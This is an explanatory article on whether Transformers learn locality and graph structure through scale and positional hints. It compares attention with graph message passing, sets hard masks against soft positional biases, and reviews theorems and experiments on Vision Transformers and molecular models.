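# Whether Transformers learn locality and graph structure from scale and positional hints

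## The claim, and the difference between a constraint and a hint

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network architecture, for machine translation. The Transformer has since become the standard design for language models and has spread to images, speech and chemistry. With older architectures in some of these fields, the designer decides before training which parts of the input may exchange information. A convolutional network reads an image through small windows, so each output of a layer depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. A graph neural network works on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges (such as atoms joined by bonds), and updates each node from the nodes that share an edge with it.

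In a Transformer, every part of the input can draw on every other part, and position enters only as an extra input or a small numerical adjustment. Whether that matters depends on whether training can supply the locality and graph structure that the designer left out. One view is that it can, given enough scale and some help with positions.

### The terms

A token is one piece of the input, which the network represents as a vector, or list of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in an image, it is usually a square patch; in a molecule, it is an atom.

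An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that a model has before it sees data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that some such preference is unavoidable, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, give a formal definition that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. It defines the bias as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and a new input, the prediction can be deduced. For example, ten points on a chart don't by themselves determine where an eleventh will fall, but we can deduce a prediction if we assume that the relation is a straight line and that the best line has the smallest squared error.

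Locality is the assumption that nearby elements matter most to each other. "Nearby" can mean adjacent pixels, adjacent words, atoms a short distance apart, or nodes a few edges apart on a graph. The assumption suits photographs because the values of nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than those of distant ones.

Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. If a picture is shifted three pixels to the right, the output of an ideal convolutional layer shifts by the same amount. A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. For graphs, the relevant transformation is renumbering the nodes. The order of a molecule's atoms in a file is arbitrary, so a graph network has to give each atom the same output whatever its number.

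### Attention and message passing

Attention is the operation through which tokens in a Transformer exchange information. For a token $i$ with vector $h_i$, the layer computes a score against every token $j$, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' vectors in proportion to those weights. Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ to the extent that the weight $w_{ij}$ is large. With $S$ for the set of all tokens and $Q$, $K$, $V$ for matrices that the network learns, the update is

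$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}\, V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Qh_i \cdot Kh_j)}{\sum_{k \in S} \exp(Qh_i \cdot Kh_k)}.$$

The formula on the right, which exponentiates and then divides by the total, is the softmax. A Transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then passes each token separately through a small network.

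Message passing is the corresponding operation in graph neural networks, and it has three steps. Each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ contributes a message computed from the two nodes' vectors. The layer combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum. It then computes the node's new vector from the old one and the combined message. In a graph attention network, a type that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced, the message is the neighbour's vector multiplied by an attention weight. Writing $N_i$ for the neighbours of $i$, the sum becomes

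$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}\, V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Qh_i \cdot Kh_j)}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(Qh_i \cdot Kh_k)}.$$

The two updates differ only in the set they sum over. Joshi (2025) concludes in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that a Transformer is a graph attention network running on a complete graph, where every node has an edge to every other. Conversely, a graph attention network is a Transformer that sums over fewer terms.

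Joshi's notation slightly simplifies both original formulas. Vaswani and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the vector dimension, and Veličković and colleagues compute the score with a one-layer network instead of a dot product. Neither detail affects which tokens enter the sum.

However, the equivalence holds exactly only for graph networks that use attention. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) sorts graph networks by how they weight a neighbour. Some use weights fixed by the graph alone, some use attention, and the most general kind allows any function of the two nodes as the message. A Transformer is a special case of the most general kind, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the relation that way, in a theorem that one Transformer encoder layer is one step of message passing on the complete graph.

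A mask converts one update into the other. It adds a number $b_{ij}$ to each score before the softmax, with $b_{ij} = 0$ where $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ and $b_{ij} = -\infty$ where it is not. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the non-neighbours drop out of both sums and only $N_i$ remains. Vaswani and colleagues had already used a mask to stop words from attending to later words during text generation. Veličković and colleagues used one to restore the graph structure, after remarking that attention among all nodes drops all structural information. In their experiments, a node's neighbourhood includes the node itself. Mijangos and colleagues prove the complementary fact that any finite score, however low, gives a weight above zero, so without a mask every token keeps some access to every other.

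One reason to do without a graph is that the data often doesn't come with one. Words in a sentence clearly interact, but Veličković notes that even human annotators tend to disagree about which graph connects them, and that the best graph may depend on the task. For atoms in space, designers usually create the edges with a rule of thumb such as a cutoff radius, as *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) observes. Another reason is that even a correct graph can be a poor route for information if too much has to pass through a few nodes. The drawback of doing without a graph, which Mijangos and colleagues assert but do not measure, is that attention over a complete graph needs a lot of data to learn which relationships are meaningful.

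### From a mask to nothing

Several options lie between imposing the graph and withholding it. To compare them, take four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, and suppose that the content scores, $Qh_i \cdot Kh_j$, are all equal, so that only information about position can separate the nodes. How much weight does node 1 give to each of the four nodes?

If a mask lets each node attend only to itself and its direct neighbours, node 1 divides its attention equally between itself and node 2. If a penalty equal to the distance is used instead, the numbers added to the scores for nodes 1 to 4 are 0, −1, −2 and −3. Their exponentials are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, and dividing each by the total of 1.55 gives weights that decrease along the path. With no positional information, all four nodes get a quarter of the attention. The last column of the table shows the weights after the content score between node 1 and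 node 4 is raised by 5, to represent a network that scores node 4's content as highly relevant to node 1.

| Information about the path | Weights on nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weights if node 4's content score rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Penalty equal to distance | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.02, 0.83 |
| None | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |

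The mask is a hard constraint, meaning structure fixed in the architecture that training cannot undo. It excludes node 4 from the sum whatever that node's content. The penalty is a positional hint, meaning information about position or connection that the model can outweigh. It favours near nodes unless there is a reason to prefer others.

*Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced a fixed penalty of this kind for language models, called ALiBi. It multiplies the distance between two words by a slope and subtracts the result from their score. The slope differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. On the four-node path, a slope of 1/2 would give weights of about 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, while a slope of 1/256 would be almost indistinguishable from no penalty. So one layer contains some heads with a clear bias toward nearby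 words and others with hardly any.

A softer option is to learn the biases during training. The language model T5 learns one bias for each distance between words, with longer distances sharing values. *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to graphs. It introduces Graphormer, a model that learns one bias for each shortest-path distance, which is the smallest number of edges between two nodes. Attention becomes more local if the learned biases fall with distance, but nothing in the design prevents them from being flat or rising.

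An encoding added to the input is an even weaker constraint. Vaswani and colleagues add to each word's vector a second vector, built from sines and cosines, that depends only on the word's place in the sentence. *Perceiver* (2021), which describes an attention-based network for images, sound and other data, attaches position vectors to the input features for the same reason, since attention by itself does not favor any particular spatial relationships. Position then affects the attention scores only through the matrices $Q$ and $K$, which have to learn to extract it. If they learn to disregard the position coordinates, position has no effect on which inputs attend to which.

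At the far end, the network is given no explicit information about word order. Attention with no mask and no positional encoding is equivariant to every reordering, so shuffling a sentence only shuffles the outputs in the same way. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a language model without any positional encoding can still make its attention scores depend on the distance between words. This is possible because such models have a mask that hides later words, so the number of words each word can attend to depends on its position. The third word can attend to three words, including itself, and the tenth can attend to ten.

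The difference between a constraint and a hint also becomes less clear when the hint is very strong. Ying and colleagues show that a Graphormer layer can reproduce plain averaging over neighbours by setting the bias to 0 at distance one and to −∞ everywhere else, which makes the bias a mask. A finite bias of −20 multiplies a node's share relative to an unpenalised node by about two billionths. Content can still outweigh a finite bias in principle, and training can still change the bias if it is learned. A masked weight is zero whatever the parameters are, so training cannot restore it.

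In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) makes the general case for hints, or "soft inductive biases", over hard constraints. Wilson's standard example of a hard constraint is the convolutional network, which is a fully connected network with most of the connections deleted and the rest forced to share values. If the data follow the assumed pattern only approximately, the constrained network cannot express the exceptions. Wilson would keep the flexible network and penalise departures from the pattern.

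Wilson illustrates the argument with a small curve-fitting experiment. He fitted three kinds of polynomial to data from functions of varying complexity: a rigid one of order 2, a flexible one of order 15, and another of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every size of training set. This shows that a well-chosen preference can replace a restriction, but not that a Transformer has such a preference, since Wilson added the penalty by hand.

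*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly argues that what large networks learn depends less on the limits of what they can represent than on their soft preferences among the things they can represent. The critics Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has hard limits, if only because it cannot consider an uncomputable hypothesis. The reply concedes the point but calls it trivial, which seems fair for such broad limits. A convolution window or a graph mask is a much narrower limit, and there the choice between a hard constraint and a soft preference has practical consequences.

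### What Joshi claims

Joshi's paper is mostly about the equivalence set out above and why Transformers suit current hardware. The claim about learning takes up one paragraph near the end. Joshi cites empirical evidence that Transformers can learn the inductive biases built into graph neural networks, such as locality, "when trained at sufficient scale". According to Joshi, this works particularly well when the model receives suitable positional encodings as hints about the input's structure, without hard constraints in the architecture.

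The paragraph reports no experiment and cites only *Perceiver IO* (2021), a successor to Perceiver that first maps the input to an internal array which does not share the input's spatial layout. That is not a test of whether attention recovers the edges of a graph. Joshi also doesn't say how much scale is enough, or whether it is data, parameters or computing power that matters. Without a figure, a defender of the claim can explain any failure by saying that the model was too small or had too little data.

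Joshi was more doubtful in 2020, when an earlier version of the essay appeared under the same title in the online magazine The Gradient. That version makes the same mathematical connection but no claim about scale. Joshi considered whether one could read the most important edges off a network trained on a complete graph, and was "not so convinced by this view yet". Joshi also asked whether an architecture with good inductive biases should be easier to train than Transformers were.

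If an inductive bias is a preference that exists before a network is trained on any data, the network cannot strictly learn one from data. It can, however, learn the structure that the bias would have supplied, for example by coming to weight nearby tokens more heavily or to treat shifted images alike. The claim is worth testing in this second sense.

### Four questions in one

The claim combines four questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether attention can represent the structure, whether a Transformer learns it in training, whether the trained Transformer then performs as well as a network with the structure built in, and whether hints help.

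Mathematics can settle whether a model can represent a computation. For example, we can show that Graphormer can reproduce neighbour averaging by writing down parameter values and checking that they give the right output. But this does not show whether training will reach those values. Veličković similarly cautions that the existence of a powerful graph network does not mean gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will easily find it.

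To learn whether training finds the structure, researchers have to examine trained models. They can measure the distance from each token to the tokens a head attends to, or change a distant part of the input and check whether the output changes. To compare performance, they have to train both kinds of network on the same data and test them on new examples. To measure the effect of hints, they have to train the same Transformer with and without them. This comparison also affects how to interpret the other results, because a model given the distance between every two nodes has not discovered the graph in the way a model without those distances would have to.

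A Transformer might learn to attend locally and still perform worse than a graph network because it used much of its training data to learn that. It might also match the graph network's accuracy without learning to attend locally, which is the possibility easiest to miss in published comparisons.

Suppose the task on the four-node path is to output, at node 1, the average of the values at nodes 1 and 2, and that node 4 has the same value as node 2 throughout the training data. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 solve the task perfectly, but so do weights of 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, which skip the neighbour and use the far end of the path. The two models will be equally accurate on both training and test data unless the test data includes inputs where nodes 2 and 4 differ. A mask would rule out the second solution, while a distance penalty would only make it less likely.

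Real data contain many such coincidences, though less tidy ones. Neighbouring patches of sky resemble distant ones, and the atoms at one end of a molecule often predict those at the other. A tie on a benchmark is therefore good evidence about how well the models perform, but weak evidence about what structure they have learned. However, researchers have few other ways to compare architectures. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that the field still lacks descriptors for comparing their inductive biases precisely without empirical evaluation, and that matching an architecture to a data set is still largely trial and error.

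## How attention can become local when it knows positions

Training can make attention local only if the attention scores can vary with position. Transformers commonly allow this in one of three ways, which differ in how easily a head can attend by position alone.

### How position enters the score

An absolute encoding adds a position vector to the token's content, as in the original Transformer. Write $x_i$ for the content of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its position vector, so that $h_i = x_i + p_i$. As Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) show in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, the score then expands into four terms:

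$$Qh_i \cdot Kh_j = Qx_i \cdot Kx_j + Qx_i \cdot Kp_j + Qp_i \cdot Kx_j + Qp_i \cdot Kp_j.$$

The first term compares the contents of the two tokens. The second links the content of token $i$ to certain positions, so that a patch of sky could attend to the top row of an image. The third links the position of token $i$ to certain contents, so that the first word of a sentence could attend to verbs wherever they occur. The fourth depends only on the two positions and is the same for every input. For a head to be local regardless of content, the fourth term must be larger for near pairs than for distant ones and must outweigh the other three.

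The same matrices $Q$ and $K$ appear in all four terms, so if a position vector and a content vector point in similar directions, $Q$ cannot amplify one without amplifying the other. A wide network has enough dimensions to separate them, but it has to learn to do so.

A relative encoding uses the offset between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. The simplest kind adds a learned number for each offset to the attention score, as T5 does for words. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for Vision Transformers, whose tokens are square patches of an image. The network learns one number for each combination of horizontal and vertical offset, so a 14 by 14 grid of patches needs 27 × 27 = 729 numbers. All 182 pairs in which one patch is directly to the left of the other share one number, so what the network learns about left-hand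 neighbours in one corner applies everywhere. Because these numbers don't depend on content, setting $Q$ and $K$ to zero makes a head purely positional.

Rotary encodings, which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), are common in language models. The network splits the vectors $Qx_i$ and $Kx_j$ into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the positions affects the score. If the arrows have lengths $a$ and $b$ and an angle $\varphi$ between them before rotation, one pair of coordinates contributes

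$$ab\cos(\theta(j-i) + \varphi),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per position. The designer fixes $\theta$, with a different value for each pair of coordinates, and the contents of the tokens determine $a$, $b$ and $\varphi$. Content and offset are therefore multiplied together, and no separate positional term exists.

### A local head from coordinates

When the input contains coordinates, we can write down a local head explicitly. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, whose earlier title had "Graph" in place of "Physical". Suppose that each token's vector holds its coordinates $r_i$, the constant 1, and its squared distance from the origin, $|r_i|^2$. In one dimension, a token at position 3 has the vector (3, 1, 9). Let $Q$ multiply everything by $-\sigma$, and let $K$ multiply the coordinates by −2 and swap the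 last two entries. The two vectors in the dot product are then

$$Qh_i = -\sigma\,(r_i,\ 1,\ |r_i|^2), \qquad Kh_j = (-2r_j,\ |r_j|^2,\ 1),$$

and the score is

$$Qh_i \cdot Kh_j = -\sigma\left(|r_i|^2 - 2\,r_i \cdot r_j + |r_j|^2\right) = -\sigma\,|r_i - r_j|^2.$$

The softmax exponentiates the attention scores, so the weights follow a Gaussian centred on token $i$ with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2\sigma}$. Since $\sigma$ is part of the matrix $Q$, training can widen or narrow the Gaussian.

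The squared distances from the token at position 0 to the tokens at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9. With $\sigma = 1$, the exponentials are 1, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001, and dividing by their total of 1.39 gives the first row of the table.

| $\sigma$ | Weights on the tokens at 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.34, 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
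| −1 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |

As the last row shows, a negative $\sigma$ makes the head attend to the farthest token, and nothing in the architecture keeps $\sigma$ positive. Coordinates therefore allow the network to learn local attention, but they don't favour it over the opposite pattern.

The attention layer needs the squared distance $|r_j|^2$ in its input. Without it, the only part of the score that varies with $j$ is $2\sigma\, r_i \cdot r_j$. For the token at 1, with $\sigma = 1$, that gives scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so most of the attention goes to the far end of the row. A network that receives only raw coordinates therefore has to compute the squares first. Kreiman and colleagues suggest that the embedding layer, which turns the raw input into vectors, or an earlier attention layer could do this.

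A rotary encoding can produce almost the same window at short range. If the two arrows are the same for every token and point the same way before rotation, the score at distance $d$ is $ab\cos(\theta d)$. For small angles this is close to $ab - \tfrac{1}{2}ab\,\theta^2 d^2$, again a constant minus a multiple of squared distance. With $ab = 8$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the multiple is 1, and the exact weights on the four tokens are 0.71, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.00. However, the cosine repeats, so a token 12 or 13 places away would score almost as highly as the token itself. A head has to combine several pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds to keep the window local over a long text.

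### From a bell curve to an inverse power

A Gaussian falls off much faster with distance than many physical influences do. The electrostatic force between two charges falls by a factor of 4 when the distance doubles. The Gaussian $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$ with $\sigma = 1$ falls by a factor of about 20 between distances 1 and 2, and by a factor of about 3,000 between distances 1 and 3.

Kreiman and colleagues get a slower decay by combining several heads of different widths. They start from an identity that holds for any power $\alpha > 0$:

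$$r^{-\alpha} = c_\alpha \int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma r^2}\, \sigma^{\alpha/2-1}\, d\sigma \;\approx\; \sum_h w_h\, e^{-\sigma_h r^2}.$$

The constant $c_\alpha$ depends only on the power. The integral adds up infinitely many bell curves, one for each value of $\sigma$, and the sum on the right replaces them with one curve per head. Each head's $Q$ matrix sets the width of its curve, and the matrices that combine the heads' outputs set the factors $w_h$.

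A few heads can approximate an inverse square well at short distances. Suppose four heads have $\sigma$ equal to 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the factors $w_h$ have the same proportions. If we scale the sum to equal 1 at distance 1, it is 0.27, 0.12 and 0.06 at distances 2, 3 and 4, while the exact inverse square is 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06. At distance 8 the sum is 0.011, below the exact 0.016, and a fifth, wider head would raise it.

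Kreiman and colleagues state the result as a proposition but describe the argument as an illustration, not a fully rigorous proof. The main gap is that the sum above uses the raw exponentials, whereas the softmax in each head divides them by their total, which depends on where all the other tokens are. In the row of four tokens with $\sigma = 1$, the token at 0 gives its neighbour a weight of 0.27, but the token at 1 has two neighbours at that same distance and gives each only 0.21. The totals also change by different amounts in different heads, because a wide window includes many more tokens than a narrow one. Factors $w_h$ that produce an inverse square for one arrangement of atoms will therefore be somewhat wrong for another.

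The proposition also covers only distances above some minimum, because an inverse power is infinite at distance zero. It therefore excludes each token's attention to itself, which has the largest weight in every one of these heads.

Attention can clearly fall gradually with distance despite these gaps. The gaps matter more if someone takes a power law fitted to attention weights, such as the one Kreiman and colleagues report for their trained model, as a sign that the network computes the physical law itself.

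### Convolution as a special case

Attention needs more than a window around each token to act as a convolution. A 3 × 3 convolution can apply a different weight to each of the nine pixels in its window, so it can, for example, detect an edge by subtracting the left neighbour from the right one. Attention weights that follow a single bell curve centred on the pixel can't do this, because they are the same for the left and right neighbours.

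Cordonnier and colleagues solve this by using one head for each pixel in the window and centring each head's curve on its pixel. If $\delta$ is the offset from the attending pixel to another pixel, and $\Delta$ is the offset to the head's target pixel, the score is $-\sigma|\delta - \Delta|^2$. Expanding the square as before shows that the relative encoding needs only three numbers, namely $|\delta|^2$ and the two components of $\delta$. As $\sigma$ grows, the curve narrows until practically all the attention falls on the target. At $\sigma = 46$, which Cordonnier and colleagues suggest, the pixels next to the target each get about $10^{-20}$ times as much attention as the target. The head then multiplies the target pixel's vector by its own matrices, which serve as the convolution's weights for that pixel. Adding the outputs of the nine heads gives the convolution.

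Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a layer with $K^2$ heads and a relative encoding of at least three dimensions can carry out any $K \times K$ convolution. For a sequence such as text, a window of $K$ words takes $K$ heads. They did not test text, and they claim only that attention has the capacity to convolve it. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021), which studies language models, describes a single head as performing a more limited convolution on text, one that uses the same weights for every coordinate of a word's vector but recomputes those weights for each input.

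Vision Transformers usually work on patches, though, and a convolution near the edge of a patch needs pixels from neighboring patches. Li and colleagues prove that nine heads are enough, one for the patch itself and one for each of the eight around it, provided the convolution window is less than twice as wide as a patch. They also prove that at least nine heads are necessary on patches for any window of 3 × 3 or more, and that the full $K^2$ are necessary on single pixels. A 5 × 5 convolution therefore takes 25 heads on pixels and nine on patches.

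When attention works on pixels, some convolutions over $K^2$ pixels need at least $K^2$ heads. For one output channel, the convolution's weights form a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each input channel. Each head can only contribute a table whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The sum of fewer than $K^2$ such tables therefore has fewer than $K^2$ linearly independent rows, while some convolutions have $K^2$.

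Li and colleagues consider their result realistic because the standard ViT-Base model has 12 heads per layer. But the theorem also requires each head to be as wide as the whole token vector, whereas most Transformers divide that width among the heads. In ViT-Base, this leaves 768 / 12 = 64 numbers per head. The output must also hold a result for every pixel in the patch. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels needs 256 numbers per output channel, so a vector of 768 numbers has room for only three channels, far fewer than convolutional networks normally use.

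The construction also needs a positional term separate from the content, so it does not work with absolute encodings alone, which *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes as the usual choice for Vision Transformers. The theorem therefore does not cover the standard model, but such models may still be able to convolve. If position and content occupy separate coordinates, as in the Gaussian construction above, $Q$ and $K$ can use the position and ignore the rest.

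### Whether training finds the structure

Both proofs choose the parameters by hand, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues tested this with a six-layer Vision Transformer that had nine full-width heads, so that each layer could represent a convolution. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs in 100 classes. From a random start, the model reached 69.8% accuracy after 400 passes through the data. They then trained a version with 5 × 5 convolutions in place of attention for 200 passes, used the construction to convert it into the attention model, and trained that for another 200. The converted model reached 78.7%, compared with 76.1% for the convolutional version alone. The attention model could therefore represent the better solution, but training from a random start did not find it with this amount of data. *ConViT* (2021) uses a similar idea but skips the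 convolutional training. It initialises most of its attention layers as convolutions, which training can then make less local.

Cordonnier and colleagues had more success from a random start when the encoding had the right form. They trained six layers of attention on CIFAR-10, a similar data set with ten classes. With the three-number encoding, the heads' centres started at random offsets, and those in the early layers settled into a grid around the attending pixel. Accuracy was 93.8%, the same as for ResNet18, a small convolutional network. It fell to 91.8% when the network had to learn the encoding, and to 87.1% when content also entered the scores. Some heads in that last model still attended to single pixels at a fixed offset. So training can find convolution-like heads even with fairly weak hints, though with lower accuracy on this small data set.

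Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, explain why gradient descent would find such heads in a simplified problem. They divide the patches of an image into groups of equal size, the same way in every image. The task is to classify each image as +1 or −1. In each image, all the patches in one randomly chosen group contain a certain feature with the sign of the label. Each of the remaining patches has a small chance of containing the feature, with a random sign. These misleading patches outnumber those in the chosen group, so a model that only takes a weighted sum over all patches is wrong on at least an eighth of images. A model needs some knowledge of the groups to do better.

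Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach attention which patches belong to the same group. At first the model learns only a little of the feature, because the random patches add too much noise. Attention scores between patches of the same group then grow faster than those between groups, because the model raises each patch's weighted average to a power of at least three, which amplifies the groups whose patches agree in sign. This reduces the noise, and the model can finish learning the feature. By the end, each patch's highest scores are exactly those for its own group.

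Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a Transformer can classify almost every image correctly even when none of a patch's highest attention scores fall within its group. Attention therefore learns the groups because of the training procedure, not because accurate classification requires it.

The proof uses a heavily simplified model with one layer and one head, whose attention depends only on positions. Training adjusts the score of each pair of positions directly, rather than through position vectors and the matrices $Q$ and $K$. The theorem gives the amount of data needed only as some polynomial in the size of a patch's vector, so we can't use it to tell whether a real data set is large enough. In ViT-Tiny, one of the smallest standard Vision Transformers, position-only attention reached 68.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, compared with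 71.9% for the ordinary version. Fixed positional patterns can therefore account for much of the performance, though not all of it.

A table with one entry per pair also contains no notion of distance, and the theorem holds just as well for groups scattered across the image. The model learns which positions belong together, so its attention becomes local only if the data have local groups. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Jelassi and colleagues cut the images into small blocks and rearranged them in the same way in every image. Convolutional networks did much worse when the blocks were small, while the Vision Transformer did as well as before. Its learned position vectors showed no local pattern until the researchers reversed the rearrangement, which revealed the neighbourhoods of the original images.

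Their theorem also requires data with the right statistics. In another test, they filled the patches with independent random noise and had a small convolutional network assign the labels. A one-layer Vision Transformer learned to predict the labels with few errors, but, as in the earlier example of the four-node path, it did not recover the structure, because its position vectors did not reveal the groups that the convolutional network had used.

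If the model does learn the groups, it can more easily learn a second data set that has the same groups but a different feature. When the attention stays fixed and only the feature has to be learned, the number of examples needed grows at most as a power of the logarithm of the number of patches. Without prior knowledge of the groups, any method needs a number of examples that grows as a power of the number of patches itself. The learned attention is an inductive bias in the strict sense for the second task, because the model has it before training on the new data.

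Later theorems relax some of these conditions. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a one-layer Transformer to copy a "teacher" network, which averages a fixed set of tokens for each output and then applies a matrix. Such teachers include one layer of a graph network in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and a convolution layer that averages over separate blocks of patches. They prove that the Transformer's attention weights converge to the teacher's. After training on a ring of 20 nodes, each node gave about a third of its attention to itself and to each of its two neighbours.

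Zhang's inputs were random noise, the case in which Jelassi's model failed to recover the groups. The difference is probably due to the training signal, since Zhang's Transformer receives the correct output for every token, while Jelassi's receives one of two labels for a whole image. In a test on handwritten digits, Zhang's model failed to match the teacher's averages for patches near the edge, which are almost always blank and so provide almost no training signal.

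Zhang and colleagues also assume position-only attention, orthogonal position vectors, and unlimited data. Even then, if the number of tokens doubles, training takes 16 times as many steps to reach the same error at the same learning rate. A more serious limit for graphs is that the teacher's connections are the same in every example. The Transformer can store them in a fixed table, which would not work for a collection of molecules that each have their own graph.

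Two other results allow the relevant positions to vary. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024), the input specifies which tokens to average, and a transformer trained by gradient descent learns to average them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, consider a harder case, in which the model must infer from the image which patches belong together. Their images come in several kinds, each divided into areas differently, and all patches in an area share a visual feature. Two positions can therefore share an area in one image but not in another, so a fixed score for each pair of positions is not enough. For this reason, Huang and colleagues argue that Jelassi's mechanism cannot fully explain how Vision Transformers learn locality.

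Their model has to reconstruct hidden patches from the visible ones. They prove that gradient descent strengthens the third of the four terms above, which links the position of one token to the content of another, while the purely positional term stays close to zero. After training, a hidden patch gives nearly all its attention to visible patches in its own area, though an area need not be contiguous. The proof again covers one layer with one head.

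The training task matters as much as the data. Huang and colleagues also analyse contrastive learning, which trains a model to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. When a similar one-layer model is trained this way on nearly the same data, every patch attends to the largest area of the image, wherever the patch lies.

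## Images: when local attention appears during training

Models far larger than the one-layer Transformers in these theorems can also learn local attention from photographs, but whether they do depends on model size, training procedure, and the amount of data.

### The Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT. It typically cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch contains 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector. It then adds a learned position vector, different for each of the 196 places in the grid. The model also uses an extra token with no place in the image, called the class token, and predicts a label from the information this token gathers.

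At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about the grid. They don't indicate that patch 2 is next to patch 1, or that patch 15 is directly below patch 1. The design uses the two-dimensional layout only to cut the image into patches and, if the model is later run on larger images, to interpolate the position vectors.

After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. The model had learned the layout of the grid from photographs and their labels. This makes local attention easy to produce, because if $Q$ and $K$ map position vectors in similar ways, the purely positional term $Qp_i \cdot Kp_j$ tends to be larger for nearby patches. But the vectors alone do not show whether the attention heads use this term.

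Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model has learned locality. Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position vectors from a ViT-Base model, so it received each image as an unordered collection of patches. In a test with five labelled images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. A model can evidently classify many photographs without information about how the patches fit together.

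### Mean attention distance

The usual measure is the mean attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues compare to the size of a convolutional network's window. For a head with attention weights $w_{ij}$, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, d_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$. Researchers then average $D$ over many images. A head that attends only to its own patch has a distance of 0, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image has a distance of about 117 pixels.

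Different attention patterns can have the same mean distance. On the four-node path from earlier, node 1 attends at an average distance of 0.5 edges under the mask and about 0.5 under the distance penalty, although under the penalty it gives some attention to every node.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers of a trained ViT, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to a small region at or near their own patch. Attention distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. They found fewer very local heads in hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the Transformer does. This suggests that local heads in an ordinary ViT perform some of the same functions as early convolutions.

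### More data, more local heads

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) examined how this pattern depends on the training data. It used JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images, and ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. The main comparison used two large models, ViT-L/16 with 307 million parameters and ViT-H/14 with 632 million. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

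After training on JFT-300M, both models had a mix of local and global heads in their two lowest layers and only global heads in their two highest. When trained on ImageNet alone, the models had no local heads in their lowest layers and were much less accurate. Raghu and colleagues conclude that a ViT needs enough data to learn local attention in its early layers, and that this attention may be important for strong performance.

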